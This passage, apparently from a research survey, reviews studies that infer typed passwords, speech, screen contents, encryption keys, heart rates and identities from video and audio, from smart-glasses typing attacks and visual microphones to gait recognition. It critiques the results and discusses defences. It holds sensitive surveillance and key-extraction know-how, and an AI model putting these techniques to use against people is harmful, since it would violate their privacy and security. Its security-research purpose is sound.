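The software tracks the phone and the typing fingers, estimates where each touch landed, and divides the probability among the keys near that point. Because it doesn't read the screen, it can't determine which layout was showing, so for most touches it has to allow for all four characters that share a position. If the four were equally likely, this would add two bits of uncertainty per touch.

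Leaked passwords help settle such cases. Orenbach and Wool counted how often each key occurs at each position in 2.19 billion of them, including key presses that switch keyboard layouts. They then combined these frequencies with the probabilities from the video, much as Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence.

The two sources complement each other. The video is good at locating touches but poor at identifying the layout. The statistics can't locate touches, but they help with the layout because they capture where people tend to put capitals and digits. For the human-chosen passwords, combining the sources left about 20 fewer bits of uncertainty than using either alone. For most of the random passwords, adding the statistics to the video made no significant difference.

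Orenbach and Wool measured success by the true password's position in the ranked list of guesses. Combining the video with leaked-password statistics moved human-chosen passwords 20 to 60 bits higher in the list than the statistics alone did. A gain of 60 bits cuts the number of guesses needed by a factor of 2^60, or about 10^18.

That comparison overstates how much the video helps, because the guessing list used without video was poor. It treated each position in the password separately, so it made no use of whole words. With that list, guessing human-chosen passwords of ten characters or more would take centuries. Yet these passwords came from a leaked collection of 905 million, and at the study's assumed guessing speed, a computer could try them all in a tenth of a second. The list did even worse with random passwords. It placed one nine-character password more than 80 bits down, meaning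 over 2^80 guesses, although a standard keyboard allows only about 2^59 passwords of that length. The 60-bit gain is therefore over this baseline, and the gain over a good password-guessing program would be smaller.

The estimated cracking times don't depend on that comparison. At ten billion guesses a second, human-chosen passwords of up to 16 characters would take hours to days to crack, and random ones of up to 13 characters would take less than an hour. Random passwords of 14 characters or more would take centuries. The jump between 13 and 14 characters is suspicious, because going from an hour to a century takes almost 20 more bits of entropy, and one more random character adds less than 7. The study used only one random password of each length, so the jump may come more from those two passwords than from the extra character.

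All these times also assume that the software has counted the keystrokes correctly, because one missed or falsely detected touch makes the whole list useless. The software counted correctly in 77.8% of the password recordings. Its rate was 100% for three participants but only 27.8% and 33.3% for the two fastest typists, whose fingers barely moved between keys. Length also mattered. The count was right for 93.8% of participants on the eight-character human-chosen password and 50% on the 16-character random one.

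Privacy screens don't help much against this method, because they make a display hard to read from the side but leave the fingers above it visible. Orenbach and Wool point out that a privacy mode that switches on for passwords may even help an attacker, since the visible change in the display shows that someone is about to type one.

In the main study, the person wearing the glasses sat 0.8 to 1 metre from the typist. Two participants then repeated one random password under other conditions:

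- **Distance:** The researchers tested 0.8 to 3 metres. The method worked up to 1.8 metres, beyond which the wearer's small head movements spoiled the video.
- **Height:** They placed the camera 10 to 90 centimetres above the phone, to represent two people sitting, two people standing, or an observer standing over someone seated. The method worked at every height, but best at 30 to 50 centimetres.
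- **Angle:** They filmed from the front, from 45 degrees and from the side. Only the front view gave consistent results. From the side, one finger sometimes hid another and the tracking collapsed.

Results on three makes of phone did not differ significantly, though again only two people typed.

### Shoulders, arms, avatars and gaze

Moving a hand also moves the arm and shoulder, so a camera may pick up information about typing even when the hands are out of view. In *Zoom on the Keystrokes* (2021), Sabra, Maiti and Jadliwala tested this on video calls by inferring what callers typed from their upper-body movements. According to Orenbach and Wool, the method found 18.9% of passwords within 50 guesses. It compared the movements with a reference list of common passwords, so it is of little use against a password that nobody else uses.

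Threatpost's *Zoom Snooping* reports that long hair, long sleeves and slow typing with one or two fingers all affected accuracy. The Hacker News (2021) reported that the researchers suggested blurring or pixelating the video, or skipping frames. Each of these removes some of the fine movement the method depends on.

Video filmed from behind a person can also reveal what they type. Orenbach and Wool describe ArmSpy++, a 2024 system that inferred PINs from changes in arm posture, with no view of the hand or screen, and was right within three guesses 83.1% of the time. That is well above the rates for a covered hand filmed from above, but the studies used different people and equipment, so the gap doesn't show that arms reveal more than hands. *BackSnoop* (2026) inferred words typed in virtual reality from the movement of people's upper arms. With 29 participants, its first 20 guesses included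 the right word 43.2% of the time for isolated words and 60.1% for words in sentences.

In virtual reality, an observer can infer what someone types without seeing the person, because headsets reproduce their users' movements in an avatar, a digital figure that others in the same virtual space can watch. Yang, Bhaskar and colleagues (2023), in *Can Virtual Reality Protect Users from Keystroke Inference Attacks?*, recorded the avatars' hands while 15 people typed English on a real keyboard. They identified between 86% and 98% of the keys for 13 of the 15, without labelled recordings or knowledge of the keyboard's layout. Adding random noise to the hand movements made the method less effective but also made the avatar somewhat less realistic.

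Eye movements can be just as revealing when people type with their eyes. Users of Apple's Vision Pro headset can select a key on a virtual keyboard by looking at it and confirm the choice with a finger gesture. Apple kept the raw eye-tracking data away from apps, but the headset used it to animate the eyes of the wearer's lifelike avatar in video calls. Anyone on the call could therefore watch the wearer's gaze move from key to key.

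In *GAZEPLOIT*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) recorded such avatars in Zoom calls with 30 participants. The table shows how often the right character was the first guess or among the first five.

| Text | First guess | First five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 92.1% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 86.1% |
| Passwords | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Passcodes | 59.1% | 73.0% |

These are rates for single characters. For complete six-digit passcodes, the first guess was right 8.3% of the time, and allowing 32 guesses raised this to 25%. The sample included only 24 different passcodes.

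The paper overstates its result for passwords. It calculates that the method reduces the search for an 8-to-12-character password to between 390,000 and 240 million combinations, which a computer could try quickly. Those figures are 5^8 and 5^12, the number of combinations when each character has five candidates. But the right character was among the five only 77% of the time. If errors were independent, the reduced list would contain an eight-character password about 12% of the time and a twelve-character one about 4%.

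Repeated characters are hard to recover from gaze, as they are from hand movements at a keypad. The eyes don't move between two identical letters, so the method tended to miss the second one. In the smart-glasses work, the fastest phone typists were the hardest to read, but people typing with their eyes became easier to read with practice, probably because their gaze became more regular.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues reported the problem to Apple. Apple's security team reproduced the method, gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2024-40865, and released a fix in version 1.3 of the headset's operating system. Few of the other leaks can be fixed so simply, because they depend on things no manufacturer controls, such as how a person's shoulders look on camera.

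### Staged typing and limits on guesses

Participants in the PIN and smart-glasses studies typed secrets the researchers gave them. In the smart-glasses study, they practised each password first and kept their fingers and the screen in the camera's view. Orenbach and Wool describe their work as a controlled feasibility study and expect lower accuracy in settings such as a train, where someone entering a familiar password may type faster, turn away or move about.

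The participants were also less varied than the public. Those in the 2021 PIN study were all white, right-handed and aged 24 to 50. Cardaioli and colleagues expected the model to have difficulty with left-handed people and people of other races unless the training data included them. The larger 2025 study also included only right-handed people.

Labelled video of people typing is slow to collect, which partly explains the small samples. Lim, Frahm and Monrose (2022) had only 229 real examples for *Leveraging Disentangled Representations to Improve Vision-Based Keystroke Inference Attacks*, from three people who all typed with the right thumb. To compensate, they added more than 60,000 simulated videos, but the simulated thumb moved in straight lines between keys, unlike real thumbs.

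Generic software without training performs far worse than these specialised models. *Empirical Evaluation of Multi-Modal Touch Detection in Over-the-Shoulder Video Surveillance* (Rashidi, 2026) combined free hand-tracking and image-processing tools and tested them on a staged clip of four key presses. The system detected three of the presses, but more than 90% of its detections were false. On five ordinary videos of people using phones, it reported a median of 57 touches per frame because it reacted to visible skin rather than to contact with the screen. Reducing the resolution of the staged clip made almost no difference, so a better camera would not have helped. The test is weak evidence about trained models, but it shows that a clear video of a hand is not enough without a good method of analysis.

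A limit on guesses affects the PIN and password results differently. The PIN studies count only the first three guesses, so their reported success rates already apply to a card that locks after three wrong guesses. The thief still needs the card or a copy of it.

A limit on guesses can protect a password, since one that is 45 bits down the list takes up to 35 trillion guesses and a login page may lock after ten. Orenbach and Wool's cracking times therefore assume that the attacker has also stolen the website's database of password hashes, which are the scrambled forms the site stores instead of the passwords themselves. The attacker can then scramble guesses in the same way on a private computer and look for a match, with no limit on attempts.

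The speed of this search depends on how the site hashed its passwords. The study assumes a fast method, but a deliberately slow one can cut guesses per second by several orders of magnitude. A ten-thousandfold cut would turn an hour-long search into one lasting more than a year. A second authentication factor protects only the accounts that use it, so a recovered password can still open an account without one if the owner reused the password there.

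### Hiding the hand, mixing the keys, or typing nothing

Shields on cash machines protect PINs only if they hide enough of the hand. Cardaioli and colleagues simulated a shield by placing a black patch over part or all of the keypad in videos where participants were already covering it with a hand. The model found 22% of five-digit PINs within three guesses when the patch covered 25% or 50% of the keypad, 17% when it covered 75%, and 1% when it covered the whole keypad.

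The late drop suggests that the model relied on the whole hand as well as the fingertips, since only the largest patch hid most of the finger joints and knuckles. Even with that patch, the model identified 33% of single digits, compared with 10% by chance, but it rarely got all five digits of a PIN right. A real shield might affect accuracy differently from a black patch because it could change how people hold their hands. It would also make the keys harder for users to see, which is why many existing shields are short.

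Without a shield, how people cover the keypad makes some difference. In both PIN studies, holding the free hand flat over the keys protected better than cupping it at the side. On the larger shop terminal in its flat position, the model found about 28% of five-digit PINs when the covering hand stayed still and about 20% when it moved. Results for moving hands varied widely, perhaps because some people did not keep their hands together.

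A randomised keypad rearranges the digits on a touchscreen, so the position of the hand no longer reveals the PIN, provided the camera can't read the screen. Some cash machines already have one. Cardaioli and colleagues worry that it would cause many mistakes, since people are used to finding the digits in their normal order.

The most effective defence on a phone is to block the view of the fingers, for example by tilting the phone towards the body. Orenbach and Wool also suggest pressing the layout-switch key a few extra times before typing the password. This leaves the password unchanged but multiplies the number of sequences an observer has to consider.

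The remaining option is to avoid typing. Fingerprint recognition, face recognition and password managers that fill in passwords automatically leave no keystrokes to observe. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key that the user's device stores and uses to prove its identity to the website. Like a second factor, these methods protect only the sign-in, and typed codes remain in use alongside them. The Vision Pro, for example, can recognise its owner by the eyes, but people still use its number pad to enter the device passcode, PINs in financial apps and two-factor authentication codes.

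## Speech, screens, encryption keys and pulse from faint sounds and small changes in video

Cameras and microphones record changes too small for anyone to notice, such as the trembling of a crisp packet when someone speaks, or the slight darkening of a face with each heartbeat. Researchers have used these changes to recover speech, on-screen text, encryption keys and heart rates. Some results required a high-speed camera or weeks of repeated measurements, while others came from an ordinary video call.

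### Averaging out the noise

A digital camera measures the brightness of each pixel with a small random error. If the errors are independent, averaging many measurements leaves the real change as it was and shrinks the error:

error of the average = error of one measurement ÷ √N

Averaging N measurements with independent random errors reduces the typical error by a factor of √N. Suppose a heartbeat darkens a patch of skin by a tenth of a brightness step, and the typical error of a pixel is two steps. In a single pixel, the error is twenty times as large as the change. Averaged over a patch of 200 by 200 pixels, the error falls by a factor of 200 to a hundredth of a step, which is a tenth of the change. Averaging works even though the camera records only whole steps, because random errors push some pixels up to the next step but not others, and the proportion depends on the true brightness.

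The measurements can come from many pixels, many frames or many repetitions of the same event. Averaging over frames blurs anything that changes during those frames, so a fast signal such as speech normally requires a fast camera. Averaging over repetitions only works if the target does the same thing repeatedly.

Averaging removes only errors that differ from one measurement to the next. When a camera shakes, every pixel shifts together, so averaging them does not remove the shift. Averaging also cannot restore detail that compression has deleted.

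### Speech from vibrating objects

Sound is a series of pressure changes in the air, which move whatever they strike. Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014), in *The Visual Microphone*, filmed crisp packets, plants and other everyday objects with a high-speed camera while sounds played nearby. The objects moved by roughly a thousandth of a millimetre, which was between about a hundredth and a thousandth of a pixel in the video.

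A pixel at the edge of a printed letter gets slightly brighter or darker as the edge shifts, so a textured surface makes tiny movements measurable. The researchers estimated the movement at every point, gave more weight to textured areas, and averaged the estimates into a single value for each moment. Played through a loudspeaker, the sequence of values is the recovered sound. Its clarity followed a rule much like the one for averaging brightness, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

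signal-to-noise ratio ∝ movement in pixels × √(number of pixels) ÷ image noise

In most of the tests, the camera stood half a metre to two metres away and took 2,000 to 20,000 frames a second under photographic lamps. The sounds were loud, from the level of an actor's stage voice to that of a jet engine 100 metres away. In the best-known demonstration, which was less controlled, the team filmed a crisp packet through soundproof glass, in sunlight alone, while someone near it recited a nursery rhyme. The recovered speech was noisy but comprehensible.

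They also compared the camera with a laser instrument that measures vibration. On an intelligibility scale from 0 to 1, six recorded sentences scored 0.59 to 0.77 from the video and 0.68 to 0.76 from the laser. The laser, an active method, worked well only after the team stuck reflective tape to the packet.

Sound is hard to recover from video of heavy, rigid objects, and a brick gave almost no signal. High-pitched sounds were also harder to recover because they move objects less. But in one experiment, the pitch of an unintelligible recording was enough to tell whether the speaker was a man or a woman.

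Ordinary cameras take too few frames a second to capture speech frame by frame, but many have a rolling shutter, which reads the picture row by row. Each row therefore records the object at a slightly different moment. Davis and colleagues used this to recover some speech from a 60-frame-a-second video of a sweet packet near a loudspeaker. About 30% of the sound samples were missing, and the method could recover nothing above about 2,000 hertz, which excludes much of the sound of consonants such as "s". A light packet near a loudspeaker is also a much easier target than a conversation across a room. The method almost certainly wouldn't work on old silent films. Davis and colleagues cite the films' low frame rates and poor picture quality as obstacles.

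Later work has mostly improved the speed and the sensors. The original program took two or three hours to process a video. *Local Visual Microphones* (Shabani, Samadfam and Sadeghi, 2018) processed high-speed video as fast as the camera recorded it, and estimated the direction of a sound from tiny differences in when it reached different parts of the scene. *Event Topology-based Visual Microphone for Amplitude and Frequency Reconstruction* (2025) uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. *Hearing the Room Through the Shape of the Drum* (2026) combines vibrations from several points on a surface and accounts for how the surface itself vibrates.

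A light bulb can also act as a microphone, because sound makes it vibrate, which slightly changes the amount of light reaching a distant observer. The first version of *Lamphone* (2020) recovered speech and singing from a hanging bulb 25 metres away, clearly enough for Google's speech recognition and the music app Shazam to identify them. In the 2022 version, Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues recovered speech with fair intelligibility from a desk lamp 35 metres away.

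The 2022 work used speech at 75 decibels, the usual level of a virtual meeting, while the Visual Microphone had needed about 95, according to the 2022 team. A drop of 20 decibels means a tenth of the sound pressure. Davis and colleagues had found that an object's movement is roughly proportional to the pressure, so the newer method had to detect about a tenth of the movement from any given object. It did so with a telescope and a light sensor that measures one brightness value very precisely, many thousands of times a second. An ordinary video of a lamp doesn't record brightness nearly as precisely or as often. The observer also needs a clear view of the bulb, and the researchers assumed that the speaker sits within half a metre of it.

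### Screens reflected in glasses and faces

Earlier researchers used telescopes to read screens from more than 30 metres away by capturing their reflections in teapots, glasses and even eyes. On a video call, an attacker doesn't need a telescope, because the target's own webcam is close to the reflection and sends the picture to everyone else on the call.

Long, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Private Eye*, tested how small the text on a screen could be before its reflection in the caller's glasses became unreadable. In a controlled laboratory with a 720p webcam, they recognised text 10 millimetres high with more than 75% accuracy. Schneier on Security's *Leaking Screen Information on Zoom Calls through Reflections in Eyeglasses* (2022) quotes a report that puts this at about 28 point, the size of a heading.

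Screen text reflected in glasses is hard to read mainly because the outer surface of a lens bulges outwards and shrinks the reflection. In one test, a 10-millimetre letter on a screen 30 centimetres from the glasses was five pixels tall in the webcam's picture. The researchers combined several frames into a clearer image, which reduced the noise much as averaging does.

Once the head had turned far enough to the side, no part of the page was visible. The cutoff was about 17 degrees with one pair of prescription glasses and about 25 degrees with a pair of lenses that filter blue light.

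Results varied widely among 20 people who took part from their own surroundings. Text on websites with unusually large type could be read from reflections in video from current webcams, but six participants' reflections gave no readable text because of poor light or the wrong angle. How far people zoomed in on the page mattered more than how far they sat from the screen.

Recognising a whole website is easier than reading its text, because large blocks of colour remain visible when letters are illegible. Long and colleagues tested ten participants with a known set of 100 popular websites and reached up to 94% accuracy. Over a remote call, they still identified 36% of the websites from one participant whose reflections showed no readable text. Both figures apply only to websites in the set.

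The researchers predicted that 4K webcams would make most headings on popular websites readable in reflections from a user's glasses. To prevent this, they built prototype software that blurs the glasses in the outgoing video. They also suggested changing the lighting and letting users test their own reflections before a call.

Skin reflects light from the screen even when a person isn't wearing glasses. Each part of the face gets most of its screen light from the area directly opposite, so a screen that is red on one side and blue on the other tints the two cheeks differently. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) used this to infer which of 28 applications a caller had open. The smallest patch of colour it could reliably detect filled a sixteenth of the screen, so the method can recognise layouts but can't read words.

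The reported accuracy was 99.32% with 24 participants on four call services, but the test was favourable in two ways. First, the program overruled any guess that didn't fit the assumption that people stay with one application for a while. Participants had used each application for one minute at a time, which fitted this assumption very well. Without this correction, accuracy was between 84% and 92%, depending on the type of application. Second, the training images apparently came from recordings of the same 24 participants, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a stranger.

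Changes to the lighting or the picture were enough to make the method fail:

| Condition | Correct application |
|---|---|
| Main test | 99.32% |
| Face 1.5 metres from the screen | 25.65% |
| Skin-smoothing filter switched on | 17.91% |
| Second screen in front of the caller | 15.09% |
| Outdoors in the shade on a sunny day | 13.99% |

A caller can therefore defeat this version with a filter that Zoom already offers, though they may look slightly artificial. Huang and colleagues think reflections in the eye itself are too small for current webcams to use on calls. Phones may be more capable. *EyeQ* (2026) reports that sensing reflections in the cornea is becoming feasible with smartphone-grade optics.

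### Encryption keys from sound and light

An encryption key is a long secret number that a computer uses to decode or sign messages. Although nobody types the key, the sound a computer makes can depend on it. The processor draws slightly different amounts of power when using different keys, and the parts that keep its voltage steady vibrate in response, often with a faint, high whine.

Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) used this sound to extract full 4,096-bit keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method, from several models of laptop in under an hour. They did this with a mobile phone 30 centimetres away and with a sensitive microphone 4 metres away. In a 2016 article quoted in *Side-channel attack*, they and two colleagues extended the range to 10 metres.

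An ordinary microphone picks up vibrations only to about 20,000 a second, so it can't follow the single steps of a processor that takes billions a second. But it can pick up the long calculations in decryption, because each has a characteristic sound that lasts for milliseconds. The researchers worked through the key one bit at a time. For each bit, they sent the laptop an encrypted message designed to make the sound of decryption depend on that bit.

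This makes the attack active by Wang and colleagues' definition, even though the microphone only records sound. The researchers needed software that decrypts messages from strangers, because a recording of a computer's normal work would not have been enough. They found it in an email add-on that decrypted such messages automatically to notify the user.

The makers of GnuPG, the encryption program in the experiment, released a corrected version on the day the results became public. It stopped the extraction of keys, although an eavesdropper could still tell different keys apart by the sound of the computer using them. Background noise is a weak defence because fans and voices are mostly lower in pitch than the sounds that reveal the key. Metal shielding that blocks radio signals also gives little protection, because its ventilation holes let the sound out.

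Nine years later, a group that included two of the same researchers obtained a key from the audio of a voice call. In Genkin, Nissan and colleagues' *Lend Me Your Ear*, the leak was electrical interference from inside the laptop, rather than sound. The laptop's microphone circuit picked it up, but a separate microphone beside it recorded no trace. The interference was still detectable after Skype, Zoom, Google Meet and two other services had compressed the audio.

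The eavesdropper therefore needs no special equipment and can be on another continent, but recovering the key took about three weeks of continuous signing. The laptop signed 20,000 different messages 91 times each, at about one signature a second. The researchers discarded outliers and averaged the measured durations for each message to detect differences of a few thousandths of a second or less.

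This averaging worked only because the software repeated exactly the same calculation whenever it signed the same message. Each signature uses a secret one-off number. Badly chosen random numbers had exposed keys in the past, so the software calculated the number from the message and the key instead. The software also had a known flaw that made the calculation slightly shorter for some of these numbers. An attacker can't use this clue if the software takes the same time for every secret number.

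Other secrets leak through a call much more easily. In the same study, a model identified which of 14 animated news websites a caller had open with 96% accuracy, using recordings of about 40 seconds. The researchers trained and tested it on one laptop under very consistent conditions, so accuracy on an unfamiliar machine would probably be lower. They recommend better shielding of microphone circuits and filtering the high frequencies out of call audio. Until those protections are in place, they advise people to treat a recording as at least as sensitive as anything the computer was processing when it was made.

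A device's power light can leak keys in a similar way. In many devices, the light shares a power line with the processor and dims slightly when the processor works harder. Nassi, Iluz and colleagues (2023), in *Video-Based Cryptanalysis*, recovered a 256-bit key from a smart card by filming the light on the card reader with a security camera 16 metres away. They recovered another key from a Samsung phone by filming the power light on a pair of loudspeakers plugged into the USB hub that was charging the phone.

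The camera's rolling shutter again let it measure faster than its frame rate. When the light filled the whole picture, Nassi and colleagues could take up to about 60,000 measurements a second from a phone that recorded 60 frames a second. Security footage that shows the light as a small dot has too few rows on the light for this. The long-range recording, which Hackread reports lasted 65 minutes, also required a reader whose light changes colour during encryption. The camera had to be close to ordinary power lights, whose brightness varies much less.

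Both demonstrations relied on flaws in encryption software that other researchers had already published. The phone's encryption method, SIKE, was obsolete by then, because mathematicians had broken it in 2022 without needing a recording. Updating the software is therefore the main remedy. Manufacturers can also add a component that smooths the power supply to the light, and owners can cover the light with black tape.

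### Pulse from the colour of a face

Ordinary video is enough to measure a pulse, without a fast camera or a computer with a flaw. The heart beats about once a second, so the video has dozens of frames for every beat, and a face on a call covers thousands of pixels.

Each heartbeat sends a wave of blood into the small vessels under the skin. Blood absorbs more light, especially green light, than the tissue around it, so the skin reflects slightly less each time the vessels fill. The analyst averages the colour of the skin in each video frame, plots the averages over time, and counts the dips.

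Changes in lighting and head movements also alter the skin's colour in the video, usually by much more than the pulse does. But they affect red, green and blue light in different proportions than blood does. Independent component analysis is a common way to use this difference. It separates a mixture of signals into parts that vary independently, one of which should rise and fall with the heartbeat.

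*Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* (2026) describes a second method that uses movement instead of colour. It tracks the head, which moves very slightly as the heart pumps blood into it. The first study of this method had an error of 2.2% compared with an electrocardiogram, or about 1.5 beats a minute at a pulse of 70. The movement is so small that a nod or a few spoken words can mask it.

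Movement also interferes with the colour method. When someone turns their head, the light on the whole cheek changes at once, so averaging over more pixels doesn't help. Regular movements are worse than random ones because nodding or exercising at about the rate of a heartbeat produces a false pulse. Test collections from the past two years focus on these problems. *Exploring Remote Physiological Signal Measurement under Dynamic Lighting Conditions at Night* (2025) covers changing light at night, and *MVRD-Bench* (2026) covers moving and partly hidden faces filmed from several angles.

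Compression also damages the pulse signal, because it shrinks video files by discarding colour differences that viewers are unlikely to notice, including those caused by the pulse. *Spatial Artifact Coherence Determines Codec Robustness in Patch-Based rPPG* (2026) links how well pulse measurement withstands compression to whether the resulting errors agree across neighbouring patches of the face. This fits the general rule that averaging tends to cancel errors that differ between patches but not errors they share. The paper also cites attempts to design compression that preserves the pulse.

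The camera records a weaker pulse signal from darker skin because melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs light on its way to the blood vessels and again on its way out. The camera's random errors don't shrink in proportion. With half the signal, an analyst needs four times as many measurements for the same clarity, because averaging improves clarity only with the square root of their number. One way to get more measurements is to use more skin. *SkinMap* (2025) looks for skin over the whole body and gives some areas more weight than others.

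These problems add up on a real call, where a person may be talking in poor light over a slow connection. An error of one or two beats per minute, measured on a still face in good light, is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on such a call, especially for someone with dark skin if most of the volunteers were pale.

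## Recognising a person by the way they walk

Walking involves much larger movements than a pulse or a vibrating crisp packet, so an ordinary security camera can record it from across a street. Gait recognition is the attempt to identify people from such video. It doesn't need a visible face or the walker's cooperation.

### From a walk to a signature

A gait system first finds the walker in each frame and separates the figure from the background. Most systems then reduce the figure to a silhouette, a small black-and-white outline. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used outlines of only 64 by 44 pixels, in sequences of 30 frames. At common frame rates, 30 frames is about a second of video, or roughly one walking cycle of two steps. Other systems reduce the figure to a skeleton by estimating the positions of the joints, typically 17, in each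 frame.

A neural network then converts the sequence into a list of numbers that serves as the person's signature. Huang and colleagues' network divides the body into horizontal strips, so that it compares heads with heads and feet with feet, and combines information from all the frames into one set of numbers per strip. Training adjusts the network until it produces similar signatures for two walks by the same person and different signatures for walks by different people.

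To identify someone, the system compares the new signature with those of known people. The usual measure is the average distance over the strips:

distance = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

Here d₁ is the distance between the two sets of numbers for the first strip, and so on for all n strips. The system's first choice is the known person at the smallest distance, and rank-1 accuracy measures how often that choice is correct. Researchers test a system on people who were not in its training data, so adding a new person to the list takes only a recording of them walking, without retraining.

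### From the laboratory to the street

For years the standard test was CASIA-B, a 2006 set of videos of 124 people walking indoors. Cameras filmed them from 11 angles as they walked normally, carried a bag or wore different clothes. Huang and colleagues' system reached a rank-1 accuracy of 99.3% for normal walking, 97.4% with a bag and 90.3% in changed clothes. It was tested on 50 of the 124 people, so random guessing would score 2%.

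Two newer collections come from uncontrolled settings. Gait3D contains 4,000 people filmed by 39 cameras in a supermarket, and GREW contains about 26,000 people filmed by 882 cameras. Good results on CASIA-B did not reliably predict good results on these collections. GaitSet, a well-known method from 2019, identified 95% of people walking normally on CASIA-B but only 36.7% of people on Gait3D and 46.3% on GREW.

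Much of that gap has since closed. In late 2026, *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) listed top scores of 85.6% on Gait3D and 85.8% on GREW. Both came from systems that combine outlines with other information, such as the positions of joints or of separate body parts. The table adds results from three more collections and gives the best figure from the comparisons by Huang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Duan, Zhou and colleagues (*MHRGait*, 2026).

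| Collection | People in the test | Conditions | Best rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | 50 | Indoors, normal walking | 99.3% |
| CASIA-B | 50 | Indoors, changed clothes | 90.3% |
| CCPG | 100 | Full change of clothes | 88.6% |
| SUSTech1K | 850 | Outdoors, all conditions | 90.6% |
| SUSTech1K | 850 | Outdoors, changed clothes | 71.8% |
| Gait3D | 1,000 | Supermarket | 85.6% |
| GREW | 6,000 | Uncontrolled settings | 85.8% |
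| CCGR-MINI | 399 | Many difficulties combined | 41.6% |

The last row shows that 85% shouldn't be taken as the general level outside the laboratory. CCGR-MINI combines changes that other collections mostly test one at a time, and even the best system is wrong more than half the time. Methods that use outlines also do much worse in the dark. On SUSTech1K, Huang and colleagues' system identified 91.4% of people in normal conditions but 29.6% at night, probably because software can't cut a clean outline from a dark picture.

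All these systems had been trained on other people from the same collection, filmed by the same cameras in the same surroundings. Lin and colleagues also tested their system on collections it had not been trained on. Its accuracy on Gait3D was 81.6% after training on Gait3D, but 26.3% after training on SUSTech1K and 28.8% after training on CCPG. Keyboard models lose accuracy on an unfamiliar keyboard for much the same reason.

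### Movement, build and clothes

A person's outline shows their build, hairstyle and the cut of their coat as well as their movement, and a network trained to tell people apart will use any of these that help. Clothing is therefore a confounder. It can raise the score in a test where people keep the same clothes on, but it doesn't help the network recognise them the next day in different clothes.

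Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMGait*, recorded 1,015 people with several kinds of sensor. They trained the same type of network on colour video and on outlines taken from that video. When people put on a backpack but kept the same clothes, accuracy was 99.2% with colour video and 94.0% with outlines. When people changed their clothes, accuracy fell to 38.5% with colour video and 47.0% with outlines. Colour doesn't help describe movement, so the best explanation is that the network trained on colour video had learned to recognise clothes. Accuracy with outlines also fell by half, so the outlines also contained a good deal of information about clothing.

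In one test on unfamiliar data, Lin and colleagues trained their system on the supermarket videos of Gait3D and tested it on CCPG, a dataset of 200 people made to study changes of clothing. The system identified 83.8% of people when only their bags differed, but 15.0% when they had changed all their clothes. Shoppers presumably wear the same clothes from one camera to the next, so the training would not have taught the network to ignore clothing.

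Accuracy also depends on which recordings are on the list. In the simpler version of their test, Hou and colleagues listed only normal walks, filmed from one angle. In the harder version, they added every other recording of the other people, including those with bags and changed clothes, without changing the searches or the right answers. For people who had changed clothes, the accuracy of recognition from outlines fell from 73.7% to 47.0%. A recording of someone in a new coat may look more like one of a stranger in a similar coat, filmed from a similar angle, than like the person's own earlier recording.

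Unlike clothing, build is part of the person and changes slowly. A system that recognises people by their build can therefore still identify someone months later, although it is not strictly measuring gait.

### Identifying people from joint angles

Duan and colleagues tried to remove build and clothing from the data. They used existing software to fit a jointed digital figure to each frame of a video and kept only the 184 numbers that set its pose, 76 for the body and 108 for the hands. They left out the numbers for bone length and body shape, so the figure copies how each person moves but has the same proportions for everybody.

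Using only these numbers, their system identified 67.8% of people on SUSTech1K, where guessing among 850 people would be right about 0.1% of the time. The right person was among its first five guesses 86.9% of the time. Clothing made little difference on CCPG, where accuracy was 68.8% when people's bags differed and 64.9% after a full change of clothes. The drop was far larger for colour video and outlines in Hou and colleagues' tests.

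The system identified 59.8% of people in SUSTech1K from the body's pose alone and 25.4% from the hands alone. Posture seems to matter at least as much as rhythm, since accuracy fell only from 67.8% to 65.6% when the researchers removed the part of the network that follows how the pose changes from frame to frame. The system may therefore depend largely on the positions people take as they walk, such as how far they lean or how they hold their fingers.

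The software that estimated the poses worked from full video, so its errors could still carry traces of build or clothing into the 184 numbers. The method can also lose accuracy in unfamiliar surroundings, and the loss depends heavily on where the new video comes from. After training on CCPG, it was 13.7% accurate on SUSTech1K but 86.3% accurate for normal walking on CASIA-B.

A plainer stick figure also identifies people. SkeletonGait, a 2024 method that uses only the positions of joints and limbs, scored 50.1% on SUSTech1K in Duan and colleagues' comparison and 63.0% in Huang and colleagues'. Replacing a video with pose data hides the face and the surroundings, but the walker may remain identifiable. Lin and colleagues say outlines are more private than colour video, but their own system identifies most people from outlines. Hou and colleagues are more careful and release their recordings,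 and the outlines and poses derived from them, only to approved researchers.

### At 100 metres and beyond

Researchers often recommend identifying people by gait when their faces are too far away to recognise. *GaitFace* (Komaty, Luevano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 people, filmed outdoors in two sessions several weeks apart. The cameras were up to 100 metres away, on the ground and at a third-floor window. The reference list contained a normal walk by each person from the first session. Walks from the second session, always in a different direction, were then matched against it.

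All four published gait systems did poorly. Their average accuracy in the various conditions ranged from 3.0% to 28.7%, where guessing among the 70 people would score 1.4%. The 28.7% came from DeepGaitV2, which was trained on the GREW dataset and identifies 77.7% of people there, even though it has to choose from thousands.

Distance was only one of the difficulties. The researchers used the systems as published, without further training on the new videos. For the ground-level recordings, they also moved the camera between sessions, and the weather and people's clothes varied. The result is therefore a fair indication of how an existing system performs in a new place, but it doesn't set a limit on what gait can reveal at 100 metres.

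Face recognition worked no better in these conditions. At 100 metres without a zoom lens, a face measured 18 by 22 pixels, and from the third floor the face-recognition systems did little better than chance. With a zoom lens at the same distance, they missed no more than 2.5% of true matches, so better optics can matter more than a better method of analysis.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has had much more success at long range with a large programme called BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range). Its recordings include people up to a kilometre away and views from drones. One of the teams built FarSight, a system that combines face, body shape and gait. Liu, Ashbaugh and colleagues (2023) explain in *FarSight* that the body-shape part tries to estimate a person's build beneath their clothes, while the gait part follows the movement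 around each joint.

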